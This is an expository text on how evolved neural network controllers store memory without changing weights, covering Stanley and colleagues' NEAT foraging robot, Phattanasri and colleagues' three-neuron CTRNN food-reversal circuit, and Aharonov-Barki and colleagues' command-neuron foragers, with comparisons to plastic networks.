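With no other input, the neuron has two stable levels, 0.98 and 0.02. It settles at the upper level if its activity starts above 0.5 and at the lower level if it starts below 0.5. Suppose it is at 0.98 when a pain signal adds −6 to its input. Its activity drops to 0.10 after one step and to almost zero after two. When the signal ends, it rises to 0.02 and stays there.

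A weaker signal has to last longer. An input of −2 takes three steps to bring the activity below 0.5, and if the input ends after two steps, the neuron recovers. An input of −1 never switches the neuron off, because the upper level exists until the input falls below about −1.07. The same figures, with the signs reversed, apply to switching it on.

| Input from elsewhere | Resting levels |
|---|---|
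| −6 | 0.00 |
| −1 | 0.01 and 0.90 |
| 0 | 0.02 and 0.98 |
| +0.5 | 0.04 and 0.99 |
| +2 | 1.00 |

### Why the robot needs the wall

In the worked example, the neuron stays off until another input switches it on. But Stanley and colleagues write that pain disables the left-turn output only "temporarily". Each trial starts with all activity at zero, so something has to switch the left-turn output on before the robot can forage. Whatever does this may also switch the output back on after pain.

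The nearby items could do this through the food sensors. If they add 2 to the example neuron's input, its activity rises from 0 to 0.12, 0.26, 0.52 and 0.90 over four steps. The same input would switch the neuron on just as quickly after the pain signal had ended, so a robot that stayed among the poisonous items would soon start eating again.

The constant bias could also switch the left-turn output back on, but it would do so shortly after the pain ended, wherever the robot was, leaving too little time for the dash to a wall. Stanley gives speeds for a set of duelling robots with the same controls, which move at most 1.33 units per step on a board 600 units wide. At that speed, the foraging robot would cover about 27 units during the 20 steps of pain and need more than 200 steps to get from the centre to a wall. The left-turn output must therefore stay off long after the pain signal ends,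 which fits a restart by nearby items better than a restart by the bias.

When the robot is up against a wall, there is nothing to eat in front of it and most of the items are far behind. If distant items add only +0.5, the neuron in the worked example stays at 0.04. The robot keeps pushing against the wall, so its sensor readings don't change and neither do its outputs. The robot's position therefore stores part of the memory, as it did for Carvalho and Nolfi's corridor robot.

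This reconstruction may differ from the real network. For instance, one of the other outputs might suppress the left-turn output. An experimenter could check by lifting the robot from the wall and putting it back among the items without resetting the network's activity. If the robot's position is part of the memory, it should start eating poison again.

### What changes in the plastic network

The plastic robot spins in place after eating poison. It no longer reacts to the items that keep passing in front of its sensors, which Stanley and colleagues take as a sign that its policy has changed significantly. Of its roughly 73 connections, 16 (22%) change in opposite directions depending on whether the trial contains food or poison. Eight of these do so with both type A and type B items. Stanley and colleagues conclude that the network has evolved an abstraction of food versus poison that does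 not depend on what the items look like. They call the solution "holistic" because the whole network contributes to it.

The evidence for this is weaker than for the fixed-weight mechanism. A Hebbian weight changes with the activity of the two neurons it connects, and many neurons will be active at different times in a robot that drives around eating than in one that spins. Some weights would therefore diverge even if they had no effect on the robot's behaviour, and this could happen for both types of item. To find out which of the 16 matter, a researcher would have to hold each one at its starting value during a poison trial.

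The lesion is also too coarse to settle the question. The plastic network can no longer do the task without its hidden neurons, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether the robot fails to stop eating or fails to find food.

### Comparison with a stop flag

Stanley and colleagues did not propose a designed solution, but a programmer would probably use a flag, which is a stored value. It would start at 0, change to 1 when the pain sensor switches on, and keep the speed at zero from then on. The program would not need the pleasure signal or the type of the items. In a network, the flag could be one extra neuron with three connections: a positive one from the pain sensor, a positive one to itself, and a negative one to the forward output.

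The evolved fixed-weight network uses an existing motor output as its flag, with "off" meaning "stop eating". The connection from the pain sensor to that output was already one of the 39 connections in the first generation, so evolution only had to add the loop and adjust the weights. A separate flag neuron would have required at least two additions, and in these runs a new neuron was a tenth as likely as a new connection. The loop may also have been useful from the start if it kept the robot turning until it faced food.

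However, a designer could save a neuron in the same way by putting the loop on the forward output and letting pain switch that output off. This network would be as small as the evolved one, and the robot would not need a wall because it would stop where it was. The evolved mechanism is much simpler than the plastic one, but not simpler than a good design. A program's flag would also still work if someone carried the robot back to the middle of the field.

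The plastic robot stays where it is and ignores the items, so it behaves more like a robot with a stop flag. Its one bit of memory is harder to find because it could be spread over as many as 16 weights.

### Why the plastic runs missed the simple solution

The plastic runs could also evolve loops, so they could have found the same solution. Stanley and colleagues suggest that weights became changeable early in evolution, which made the simple solution unworkable because it depends on reliable weights.

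Their learning rule makes it possible to check this on the worked neuron. For a negative connection of strength *m*, the change per step is

−*a*(*W* − *m*)*xy* + *b*(*W* − *m*)*x*(1 − *y*),

where *x* and *y* are the activities of the sender and receiver, *W* is the largest weight in the network, and *a* and *b* are the rates of growth and decay. Let *W* be 8 and both rates 0.1. The bias counts as a negative connection of strength 4 from an input that is always 1. While the neuron is active, the bias loses about 0.4 in the first step and more in each step after that, and it is gone after eight. The neuron then has only one resting level, close to 1. Pain can still push it down, but it switches itself on again as soon as the signal ends. The loop itself hardly changes, because the corresponding rule for positive connections keeps it at about 7.8.

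The explanation therefore works for this neuron, although the bias fails rather than the loop. But every genome also included a rule that leaves weights fixed, so any network from the fixed-weight runs could have appeared in the plastic runs if its connections had pointed to that rule. Plasticity made the simple solution harder to find and easier to lose through mutation, but did not rule it out. A researcher could test this by starting a plastic run from a finished fixed-weight network and checking whether its loop survives.

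The mutation method may have made things worse. As described, each mutation of a learning rate added a random value between 0 and 0.5, so mutation could raise a rate but never lower it. When rates can evolve freely, they often end up small or negative. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) reports 30 such runs on each of two tasks, CartPole (balancing) and Acrobot (swinging). On CartPole, 21 runs ended with a negative rate. On Acrobot, the rates showed no clear trend towards either sign, but their sizes clustered between 0.001 and 0.05, in a permitted range of up to 0.1.

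### NEAT with reward-modulated plasticity

Stanley and colleagues concluded that researchers should add learning rules to the search only when they have a reason to. Evolution also had a low success rate with plastic versions of the continuous-time networks in the next section. Lin and Chen found the opposite in *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026). They compared standard NEAT with versions in which weights also change during each trial, using 30 runs per method on four simulated control tasks. In their simplest rule, a weight changes in proportion to the reward multiplied by the activities of the two neurons it connects.

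| Task | Best plastic version | Standard NEAT | Only wiring evolves, no plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole) | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Lunar Lander | 324 | 312 | 313 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 2,984 | 2,680 | 2,297 |
| Bipedal Walker | 233 | 150 | 195 |

*Average best scores in the final generation, from Lin and Chen.*

All three plastic versions beat standard NEAT significantly on every task except CartPole, where every method reached the maximum. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the researchers chose the best of 16 settings for each plastic version but only the best of four for standard NEAT. On Bipedal Walker, NEAT also did better with weight mutations off and a population of 300 than with them on and a population of 100. The plastic versions' advantage shrinks by more than half when measured against the better control.

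Lin and Chen attribute the 2003 result to learning rules that depended only on correlated activity, with no reward term. This is plausible because, in the foraging task, a negative reward would weaken the connections that were active when the robot ate the poison, including those that had steered it there. But Lin and Chen did not run their method on that task. The task is still in use, and *Adaptability of Improved NEAT in Variable Environments* (2022) used it to test other versions of NEAT.

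The CartPole results have no bearing on the 2003 conclusion, because every method reached the maximum. The other three tasks are relevant to the advice to avoid plasticity without a good reason, because they show that plasticity can help evolution find better controllers. Their learning rules are also fixed in advance, so evolution has no extra parameters to search, which avoids one of the drawbacks that Stanley and colleagues identified. But none of the four tasks contains a hidden fact like the poison, which the robot must discover and then act on, so the results don't contradict the finding that a network can change its behaviour after a single outcome without changing any weights.

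By 2004, Stanley had moved to the more balanced view that fixed-weight networks suit tasks that need one definite switch, while plastic networks suit changes that affect the whole environment, such as dimmer light. The foraging experiment supports only the claim about fixed-weight networks, because it did not include a change to the whole environment.

*Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) gives better evidence that plasticity is sometimes necessary. In that study, a small recurrent network had to learn many different tasks from error signals. When the experimenters repeated the evolution without plasticity, the network learned neither the training tasks nor a new one, even though they had picked an easier new task for this test. They had expected it to fail because the network was small and had many tasks to learn. The foraging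 robot, by contrast, only has to store one bit, which a single neuron can hold.

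## A three-neuron circuit that learns which food is edible

The robots of Togelius and of Stanley and colleagues need to change their behaviour only once per trial, but in the food task of Phattanasri and colleagues, the edible food changes repeatedly and without warning. Each time, the agent has to reverse its response to both smells after a single bad outcome. The best solution they evolved has three neurons and fixed weights, and they mapped how it behaves under every input it receives.

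### Neurons with their own time constants

The circuit is a continuous-time recurrent neural network, or CTRNN. Its neurons do not jump to a new activity at each step. They move gradually, each at its own speed, towards a level that depends on their inputs. The state of neuron *i* follows the differential equation

τᵢ d*y*ᵢ/d*t* = −*y*ᵢ + Σⱼ *w*ⱼᵢ σ(*y*ⱼ + θⱼ) + *s*ᵢ*S* + *r*ᵢ*R*

where

- *y*ᵢ is the neuron's state and d*y*ᵢ/d*t* is its rate of change
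- τᵢ is the neuron's time constant (the larger it is, the more slowly the neuron changes)
- *w*ⱼᵢ is the weight of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, and the sum runs over all neurons, including *i* itself
- θⱼ is the bias of neuron *j*
- σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) converts a state plus its bias into an output between 0 and 1
- *S* is the smell input, *R* is the reward signal, and *s*ᵢ and *r*ᵢ are the weights with which they reach neuron *i*.

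The output of neuron 1 controls the mouth, which is open when the output is near 1 and closed when it is near 0. A three-neuron circuit has 21 evolvable numbers: nine connection weights, six sensor weights, three biases and three time constants.

The time constants matter because signals in this task last only 10 time units. In time *t*, a neuron with constant total input and time constant τ covers a fraction 1 − e^(−*t*/τ) of the distance to its final level. In 10 units, a neuron with a time constant of 1 covers nearly all of that distance, while one with a time constant of 75 covers only 12%. Evolution started with time constants between these two values, so one circuit can combine fast and slow neurons.

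### One trial

The task is a simplified version of experiments on the sea slug *Aplysia*, in which Chiel and others had studied how animals learn that a food is inedible. One food gives a positive smell signal ("up") and the other a negative one ("down"). In environment A only the up food is edible, and in environment B only the down food is. A trial runs as follows:

1. The smell is on for 10 time units.
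2. The smell stops, and for the next 10 units the program compares the mouth with the correct action.
3. Nothing happens for 8 to 10 units.
4. The reward signal is on for 10 units.
5. Nothing happens for 16 to 24 units, and the next trial begins.

The reward is 1 − 2*E*, where *E* is the mouth's average error on a scale from 0 to 1. A correct action earns +1, a wrong one −1, and a half-open mouth 0. Refusing edible food also earns −1, so the reward depends on whether the decision was correct, not on whether the circuit ate. The circuit has to keep its mouth in position after the smell has gone and retain information about the environment from one trial to the next.

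### Strategies that stop at 50%

Fixed rules for opening the mouth score only 50% on random sequences. An agent that ignores smell and takes whichever action was the better choice last time also scores 50%, because it is right only when the current food is the same as the last one. Its behaviour looks more like learning than a fixed rule does, and it follows the Law of Effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike formulated in 1898.

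These strategies do better when the trials are unbalanced. If 80% of the items were the same food, the Law of Effect would be right 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If 80% of the trials took place in environment A, the fixed response that suits A would score 80%. Random starting populations always contained some agents with fixed strategies, and on unbalanced trials these could take over before a real learner appeared. Phattanasri and colleagues therefore tested every network on all possible orders of the two foods and randomised the environment.

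### Making small improvements count

Even with balanced trials, an early learner with badly timed mouth movements can score lower than a non-learner with precise ones, and selection then removes it. The researchers reduced this risk by giving most weight to the middle of the 10-unit judging period. An error at either end counts for less than 1% as much as an error in the middle.

The trials also have different weights in the fitness score. The first has zero weight because no agent can know the environment yet. In a longer sequence, the second trial has half the weight of the fourth and later ones, and the third has 80%. The weights reset after each change of environment, so the score does not penalise the one mistake that even a perfect learner must make.

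Sequence length caused another problem, because networks that evolved on short sequences often failed on longer ones. They could respond to a change of environment early on, but not after their initial activity had died away. Long sequences avoid this, but they are slow to run and make differences in fitness between learners and non-learners harder to detect. The researchers therefore started with sequences of two trials and increased the length to three, six, seven and then eight, each time waiting until the best network consistently scored above 95%. From the six-trial stage onwards, the environment changed once, in the middle of each sequence.

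More than 100 evolutionary runs with different combinations of these measures showed that the weighting within trials, the weighting across trials and the gradual lengthening were all necessary. Phattanasri and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the task's rigid, all-or-nothing structure rather than to learning itself, and suspect that learning would evolve more easily in a more natural setting.

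### Eight successes in ten

The first 12 searches used six neurons, and eight succeeded. In the best of these circuits, one or two neurons were often stuck fully on or off, which suggested that fewer neurons would be enough. Eight of ten searches with three neurons then succeeded, as did seven of ten with four.

The best three-neuron circuit reached a fitness of 99.99% during evolution. It scored 99.97% when tested on 500 sets of all 1,024 possible ten-trial sequences, which were longer than any used during evolution. It also handled a sample of sequences of up to 50 trials, and pauses well outside the range it had evolved with.

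The circuit's fitness had risen in steps. On the 16 three-trial sequences, it plateaued near 0.75 (correct behaviour on 12 sequences), then near 0.84 (slightly inaccurate behaviour on 14) and then near 0.94 (correct behaviour on 15). Evolution thus assembled the solution case by case. Fitness dropped sharply when six-trial sequences were introduced, then recovered. It did not drop again at seven or eight trials, because by then the circuit had a method that worked for any length.

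### Five inputs, five sets of attractors

The three neuron states define a point in a three-dimensional space, and the circuit's activity is the movement of this point. While the inputs stay constant, the equation gives the point one direction and speed at every location. An equilibrium is a location where the point does not move. It is an attractor if the point returns to it after any small push, and a saddle if the point approaches it along some directions and leaves along others. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting locations from which the point ends up at that attractor.

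The whole arrangement of equilibria changes when the input changes. Phattanasri and colleagues treated the reward as exactly +1 or −1, which leaves five input conditions, and located the equilibria for each.

| Input | Number of attractors |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Up smell | 2 |
| Down smell | 1 |
| Positive reward | 2 |
| Negative reward | 1 |

Without input, the circuit has two attractors, which lie on the left and right of the researchers' plots. The circuit remembers environment A by staying in the right attractor's basin between trials, and environment B by staying in the left one's. In the following sequence, the agent smells the up food three times, and the environment changes after the first trial.

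| Phase | Trial 1, environment A | Trial 2, environment B | Trial 3, environment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up smell | Heads for the right attractor | Heads for the right attractor | Starts on the left and takes a different path |
| Smell off, mouth judged | Open, correct | Open, wrong | Closed, correct |
| Reward signal | Positive, stays on the right | Negative, moves to the upper left | Positive |
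| Pause | In the right basin | In the left basin | In the left basin |

The circuit's weights do not change. In trials 2 and 3 it gets the same smell in the same environment, but it starts from a different basin in each trial, so it produces a different mouth movement.

### How one signal can switch the memory both ways

Negative reward has to move the point from right to left when the environment changes to B, and from left to right when it changes back. But while negative reward is on, there is only one attractor. If the signal lasted long enough, the point would end up there from either side, and the circuit would lose its memory. The circuit can switch both ways only because the signal ends while the paths from the two sides are still apart. Phattanasri and colleagues note that the saddles can make the point's path depend strongly on where it starts.

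A single neuron could not switch in this way, because its state moves along a line, and two points on a line that receive the same inputs can never pass each other to trade places. With two or more neurons, the points can go around each other. As an invented example, suppose the two attractors are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the vertical axis separates their basins. Negative reward makes the point spiral around the origin, completing half a turn and halving its distance from the origin in 10 time units. A point starting at the right attractor then ends at (−0.5, 0), in the left basin, and a point starting at the left attractor ends at (0.5, 0), in the right basin.

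In this example, a signal of 20 units would take each point through a full turn and leave the memory unchanged. The evolved circuit follows a more complicated path, but where it ends up probably also depends on how long the reward signal lasts. This is a prediction, because the researchers report varying the pauses but not the signals. The same prediction applies to the down smell, which also leaves only one attractor and would erase the memory if it never stopped.

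Brains may combine resting states and movement in a similar way. *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex and recurrent neural networks* (Kim, Chow and Averbeck, 2025) analysed activity in two monkeys and 40 artificial networks during a task in which the better of two options changed once. Activity that reflected the probability of a change was stable at the start of each trial but moved substantially during it, and the starting state predicted the movement. However, the networks had been trained to imitate a statistical model of the monkeys' strategy, which switches options a few trials after the change. Rewards were also unreliable, so the monkeys and networks had to accumulate evidence over several trials.

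### From moving activity to a table of states

To summarise the circuit's behaviour, Phattanasri and colleagues recorded where the point was at the end of every smell and reward signal over many trials. The locations fell into fairly distinct clusters, which the researchers labelled by the preceding signal and the environment. If each cluster counts as one state, the circuit works like a finite state machine, which has a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows each input.

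The machine has eight states, each labelled with a letter and a number. The letter shows which environment the circuit's responses suit. The number shows the last signal: 1 for positive reward, 2 for the down smell, 3 for the up smell and 4 for negative reward.

| Current state | Mouth after smell | Up smell | Down smell | Positive reward | Negative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 or A4 | – | A3 | A2 | – | – |
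| A2 | Closed | – | – | A1 | B4 |
| A3 | Open | – | – | A1 | B4 |
| B1 or B4 | – | B3 | B2 | – | – |
| B2 | Open | – | – | B1 | A4 |
| B3 | Closed | – | – | B1 | A4 |

Suppose the circuit is in A1 when the environment changes to B. An up smell takes it to A3, and the mouth opens. Opening is now wrong, so a negative reward follows and takes the circuit to B4. The next up smell takes it to B3, and the mouth stays closed.

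A1 and A4 lead to the same next state for every input, as do B1 and B4, so merging each pair would not change the machine's behaviour. The extra states reflect activity that takes one more trial to settle after a change of environment. Merging leaves six states. Each environment has one for waiting, one for an open mouth and one for a closed mouth.

This is also the machine a designer would write. As a program, it needs one stored bit for the environment and two rules:

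- Open the mouth for an up smell in A or a down smell in B, and otherwise close it.
- After a negative reward, flip the bit.

The program does not need to remember which food or action led to the negative reward, because in this task a negative reward always means that the stored environment is wrong. But it must open the mouth for a smell in one environment and close it for the same smell in the other. No single neuron can compute this from the smell and the bit by adding up its inputs and applying a threshold. The evolved circuit shows this reversal in the output of neuron 3, which closely follows the mouth in environment B and is nearly its mirror image in A.

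### Why the match with the designed machine is unsurprising

All the successful fixed-weight circuits worked as finite state machines. The machines differed between searches, but all reduced to the same minimal machine. Similarly, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey, notes that networks trained on the same task can have very different weights but the same arrangement of resting points.

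Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that any recurrent network that performs a finite-state computation must organise its activity to mimic the states of the minimal machine for it. A circuit that solves the food task almost perfectly must therefore contain this machine in some form, whether it was evolved, trained or designed. The machine's presence in the evolved circuit is thus not evidence that evolution favours the designer's solution. Evolution's own contribution is the extra states and the three-neuron dynamics that produce the transitions.

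Larger networks may have many extra states. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) studied agents trained by reinforcement learning to adapt to new tasks with their weights fixed, such as learning which of two options gives a reward more often. It compared each agent with the mathematically ideal solution by trying to translate the states of each into those of the other. The standard agents earned close to the ideal reward on most tasks, but translating the ideal states into the network's states worked badly because the network kept distinctions that the ideal solution does not need.

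Translation in the other direction was weak evidence of a match. In the two-option task, even untrained networks passed this test, because their activity holds a needlessly detailed record of past inputs, from which a powerful enough translator can calculate almost anything. For the food circuit, the transitions and mouth movements are therefore better evidence than the clusters alone. The researchers also used the environment as a label, so the extraction did not find the two environments on its own.

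### What the table leaves out

The table leaves out time, so it would be misleading to read it as showing four permanent states. Right after a smell, the circuit must be in one of four different states, one for each combination of smell and environment. But it has only two attractors without input, so if the reward never came, at least two of these states would eventually become the same. This does no harm if the circuit forgets the smell and remembers the environment, which would explain why it coped with longer pauses.

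It also does not show what happens after an unusual disturbance. The circuit tolerates small changes to its states, but a larger push could move it outside all the clusters. The same limit applies when engineers extract small machines from trained networks for practical use. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how to extract machines that imitate a recurrent network's decisions as closely as possible, so that the machines can be formally checked. The imitation is based on sampled behaviour, so a check of the machine does not necessarily apply to the network in situations outside the sample.

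Kolen (1993) warned in *Fool's Gold* that extraction can produce a machine that the network does not implement. This can happen when tiny differences in the network's starting state grow into large ones, or when a researcher reduces continuous activity to a few discrete measurements, such as by sampling only at the end of each signal. The machine extracted from the food circuit is unlikely to be an illusion, because the circuit succeeded over long sequences and with unfamiliar pauses, and growing differences would eventually have caused mistakes.

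Whether a finite machine is a good description also depends on the task. In a follow-up paper, *Associative learning on a continuum in evolved dynamical networks*, Izquierdo, Harvey and Beer evolved fixed-weight CTRNNs to associate food with a temperature. When the temperature came from a short list, the best circuits behaved much like finite state machines. When it could take any value in a range, they could not extract a finite machine and described the circuit with a continuous one instead. The food circuit's neat table therefore reflects both the network and its task, which had two smells, two actions and two environments.

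### Adding plastic connections

Phattanasri and colleagues repeated the experiment with plastic connections that followed the covariance rule, the rule behind two of the three connections in Togelius's switch. All the searches with four or five neurons failed, and only two of 15 with six neurons succeeded. Many of the others never solved the three-trial sequences. The searches could have produced a fixed-weight solution by setting every learning rate to zero, but none did.

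The researchers were reluctant to interpret so few runs. But eight of 12 six-neuron searches had succeeded without plasticity, and a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The reason is less clear, but evolution may have had more to search, because a plastic six-neuron network has 90 evolvable numbers rather than 60. The better of the two successful plastic circuits evolved in about half as many generations as the best fixed-weight one and scored 95.4% on the ten-trial test.

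The weights of this circuit's plastic connections changed as fast as its neural activity. They acted more like additional neurons and did not serve as a slow store of experience. The learning rates averaged 0.23 per time unit, and at this rate a connection can cover up to 89% of the distance to its maximum weight during a single 10-unit signal.

The researchers then tried to force a more conventional use of plasticity by limiting the learning rates to 0.03. They varied the number of neurons, the set of plastic connections and the learning rule, but no search fully succeeded. The best network reached a fitness of 0.9 after 1,000 generations. Much like Togelius's robot, it could adapt when the environment changed one way, but not when it changed back.

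This failure may be due more to the task than to plasticity. At a rate of 0.03, a weight can cover at most 25% of the distance to its maximum during a reward signal, and about 58% by the start of the next trial. But the task requires a complete reversal after one mistake. Slow plasticity is better suited to gradual improvement over many trials, which this task never rewards.

### Is learning a separate kind of mechanism?

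Based on these results, Phattanasri and colleagues suggest that learning may not be a natural kind, that is, a category that corresponds to a real division in nature. Animals change their behaviour over anything from milliseconds to a lifetime, and the researchers doubt that a sharp line separates learning from other changes in behaviour. They also point out that neural activity and changes in synapses (the connections between biological neurons) happen at overlapping speeds. On this view, it would be better to study the dynamics of behaviour as a whole.

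The fixed-weight circuits are good evidence for part of this argument, because they learn an association without changing any connection. The fast plastic circuit also shows that changing weights need not form a separate learning system. But neither result shows that the distinction is useless, because setting the three neuron states to zero would erase everything the fixed-weight circuit had learned, whereas a memory in slowly changing weights would survive.

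Experiments on mice suggest that the difference also matters in brains. In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (2023), Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues trained mice to lick left or right for water, with the better side changing every 60 to 80 trials. Over many sessions, the mice got better at following the changes. In the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, the researchers used light to block an enzyme that neurons need to strengthen synapses. Blocking it throughout training slowed the mice's improvement. Blocking it in expert mice had no detectable effect on how they adjusted from trial to trial, but silencing the region's activity in experts largely removed the influence of past rewards on their choices.

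These mice appear to learn in two ways in the same region, slowly through changes in synapses and quickly through activity. Each blocking experiment used only five mice, and other forms of plasticity or other regions may contribute to the fast learning. Still, the result supports only the weaker form of the suggestion, that "learning" covers more than one mechanism, as Phattanasri and colleagues argue. The mechanisms can be distinct enough for an experimenter to block one and leave the other working.

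In *Levels of Dynamics and Adaptive Behavior in Evolutionary Neural Controllers*, evolved CTRNNs and plastic networks performed about equally well on two tasks, but the plastic networks did significantly better when the relationship between sensors and movements changed after evolution.

### Attractors in networks trained by reinforcement learning

Researchers now use similar methods on much larger networks that did not evolve. In *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks of 250 neurons to judge one of two noisy signals and ignore the other. To find the networks' attractors, they kept the signals on for longer than usual and let the activity settle.

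As in the food circuit, a choice between two options depended on two attractors. During training, accuracy rose above the 50% chance level just as these attractors separated. When the networks processed incoming evidence, their activity often settled into a lasting oscillation instead of coming to rest. Networks trained on correct answers rather than rewards almost always came to rest. The training method can therefore affect which attractors a network develops, but the researchers have not yet tested whether the oscillations help it decide.

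The food circuit has a harder memory problem in one respect. Kononov and colleagues' networks received an input indicating which signal mattered, so they did not have to discover the context. Reward shaped their weights during training but was not an input, so they could not learn from it afterwards. Their two attractors hold a decision until the end of a trial, while the food circuit's attractors carry what the agent has learned into the next trial.

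Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closer to the food experiment in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*. They used evolution strategies, a type of evolutionary algorithm, to produce fixed-weight networks that find their way through unfamiliar mazes. Each network faced the same maze repeatedly and kept its activity when it returned to the start. After a few attempts, its activity settled into a limit cycle, a closed loop to which it returned after a disturbance. To test whether the stored activity guided the agent, they inserted the parts most closely related to its route and randomised the rest. The agent then typically reached its efficient route after about 50 steps instead of about 250.

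Networks that Li and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning on video games also settled into loops. A task that repeats the same journey favours a loop, just as a task that requires remembering one bit through a pause favours two resting states. But the evolved networks solved mazes while the trained ones played games, so the study cannot separate the effect of evolution from that of the task.

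## Foraging agents whose behaviour is switched by one neuron

Phattanasri and colleagues could plot every resting state of their food circuit because it had only three neurons. The foragers that Aharonov-Barki and colleagues evolved had between 15 and 50 neurons, too many for such a plot. The researchers instead used clamping and found the single neuron that switches the agent between searching the arena and feeding in one area. Their paper appeared in *Neural Computation* in 2001, and the group later developed lesion methods for networks in which no single neuron stands out.

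### Food in one corner, poison everywhere

The agent lives for 150 steps in a walled arena of 30 by 30 cells. The program scatters 250 poison items over the whole arena and 30 food items over a zone of 10 by 10 cells in the south-west corner. The agent starts in a random cell, facing a random direction. Its fitness is the number of food items it eats minus the number of poison items it eats, with the difference divided by 30, so the maximum is 1.

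Four probes read the cell the agent stands on and the three cells ahead of it (front-left, front and front-right). They can distinguish an empty cell from a wall or a resource, but not food from poison. A smell probe can distinguish food from poison, but only in the cell the agent stands on, and it gives random readings when that cell is empty. The agent therefore has to combine two sensors to recognise food. Four motor neurons control stepping forward, turning left, turning right and eating. Eating works only if the agent does not move or turn in the same step, so every attempt takes time.

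The experiment had four versions. Some agents also had a position sensor, which gave their coordinates but not the direction they faced, and in some arenas the agents could sense the border of the food zone. Of these two additions, only the position sensor affected how the switching neuron worked.

Each neuron is binary, active (1) if its weighted inputs exceed a threshold and silent (0) otherwise. Each motor neuron and interneuron receives connections from every neuron in the network, including itself. A network of 15 neurons, five of them sensory, therefore has 150 weights, which stay fixed during the agent's life.

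### Finding the switch by clamping

The best agents had two modes, exploring and grazing. When exploring, they moved in straight lines, turned at walls and ignored resources on either side. When grazing, they turned to inspect those resources and stayed within a small area. They ate any food they stepped on in both modes. They mostly explored outside the food zone and grazed inside it.

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues measured how much the behaviour changed when they clamped one interneuron active, which makes the agent explore, or silent, which makes it graze. These are average results for two agents over 2,000 lives:

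| Agent and state of the neuron | Steps to reach food zone | Steps to return after leaving | Turns towards resources at the side | Share of visited area covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No position sensor, unclamped | 55.7 | 24.2 | 22.5% | 0.22 |
| – clamped active | 53.5 | 93.7 | 17.1% | 0.16 |
| – clamped silent | 113.8 | 15.2 | 30.1% | 0.53 |
| Position sensor, unclamped | 45.4 | 13.5 | 23.0% | 0.30 |
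| – clamped active | 44.0 | 53.5 | 4.9% | 0.21 |
| – clamped silent | 105.2 | 12.5 | 37.7% | 0.63 |

*The last column divides the number of cells visited by the area of the smallest rectangle that contains them.*

An agent clamped in the exploring mode finds the food zone quickly but takes a long time to return after leaving it, while one clamped in the grazing mode returns quickly but takes about twice as long to find the zone. The unclamped agents find the zone about as fast as the explorers, and the one with a position sensor also returns almost as fast as the grazer. The modes differ less in the agent without a position sensor. Even with its neuron clamped active, it turned towards 17% of the resources at its sides, so it did not ignore them completely.

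The researchers call this interneuron a command neuron, a term from biology for a neuron whose activity sets off a whole pattern of behaviour. Biologists proposed the idea around 1950 and have since reported such neurons, some of which respond to food, in crayfish, lobsters, crabs and the sea slug *Aplysia*. Ruppin considers the resemblance close but points out that real command neurons also depend on chemical signals, which these networks lack. Animals often have several command neurons that act together.

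The task may also partly explain why a single neuron acts as the switch. According to the preprint by Aharonov-Barki and colleagues, agents that evolved with a food zone in the middle of the arena searched along diagonals and still appeared to have two modes, but no single neuron switched between them.

### Two mechanisms behind the same activity map

In both types of agent, the command neuron is silent in and around the food zone and active elsewhere. A researcher who only recorded its activity might call it a place cell, like the neuron that Floreano and colleagues found in their battery-charging robot. The experimenters moved the food to find out what the activity depended on.

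| Food zone | Agent with position sensor | Agent without position sensor |
|---|---|---|
| South-west corner, as in evolution | Neuron silent in the corner | Neuron silent in the corner |
| Moved elsewhere | Neuron still silent in the old corner, score near zero | Silent region moves with the food |
| Two zones | Grazes only in the south-west corner | Grazes in one zone, then explores and grazes in the other |

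The neuron responds to the agent's coordinates if the agent has a position sensor, whether or not there is food at that location. In agents without the sensor, it responds to recent meals, and its activity is linked to location only because food is found in particular places.

The position-driven neuron also depends on the direction the agent faces. When the agent faces north or east, away from the food corner, the region where the neuron is silent extends further in that direction. An agent that has just wandered out therefore keeps grazing for a while, which makes it more likely to turn back. No sensor detects the agent's direction, so most of this effect must come from activity left over from earlier steps. A simple delay would be enough, because an agent facing east has usually come from the west, and a neuron that is slow to switch on will still be silent just east of the zone. So these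 agents probably have some memory too, although they need it less.

### A memory that ends at random

Without a position sensor, an agent gets the same readings from a resource at its side whether it is inside the food zone or far away. An agent that inspects every such resource takes too long to reach the zone, and one that inspects none misses most of the food, so both strategies score close to zero.

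The evolved agents solve this problem with a short memory of their last meal. The command neuron is normally active, which makes the agent explore. Eating silences the neuron at once, and with every step after that it is more likely to be active again. While the agent keeps finding food, the neuron is mostly silent and the agent grazes. When meals stop, the agent soon goes back to exploring.

The neuron becomes active again by chance. Its threshold is about one standard deviation above the average input it receives from the rest of the network. This input fluctuates as the agent passes different resources and as the smell probe gives random readings on empty cells. If the input followed a bell curve, it would exceed the threshold in about 16% of steps. Once a fluctuation has activated the neuron, a strong positive connection to itself keeps it active until the next meal, which strongly inhibits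 it. The left-turn output in Stanley and colleagues' robot had a similar connection to itself, but pain, rather than food, interrupted its activity.

The agent responds differently to the same readings after a meal, which is learning in the minimal sense. The change usually lasts only a few steps, with an average silent period of 4.74 steps.

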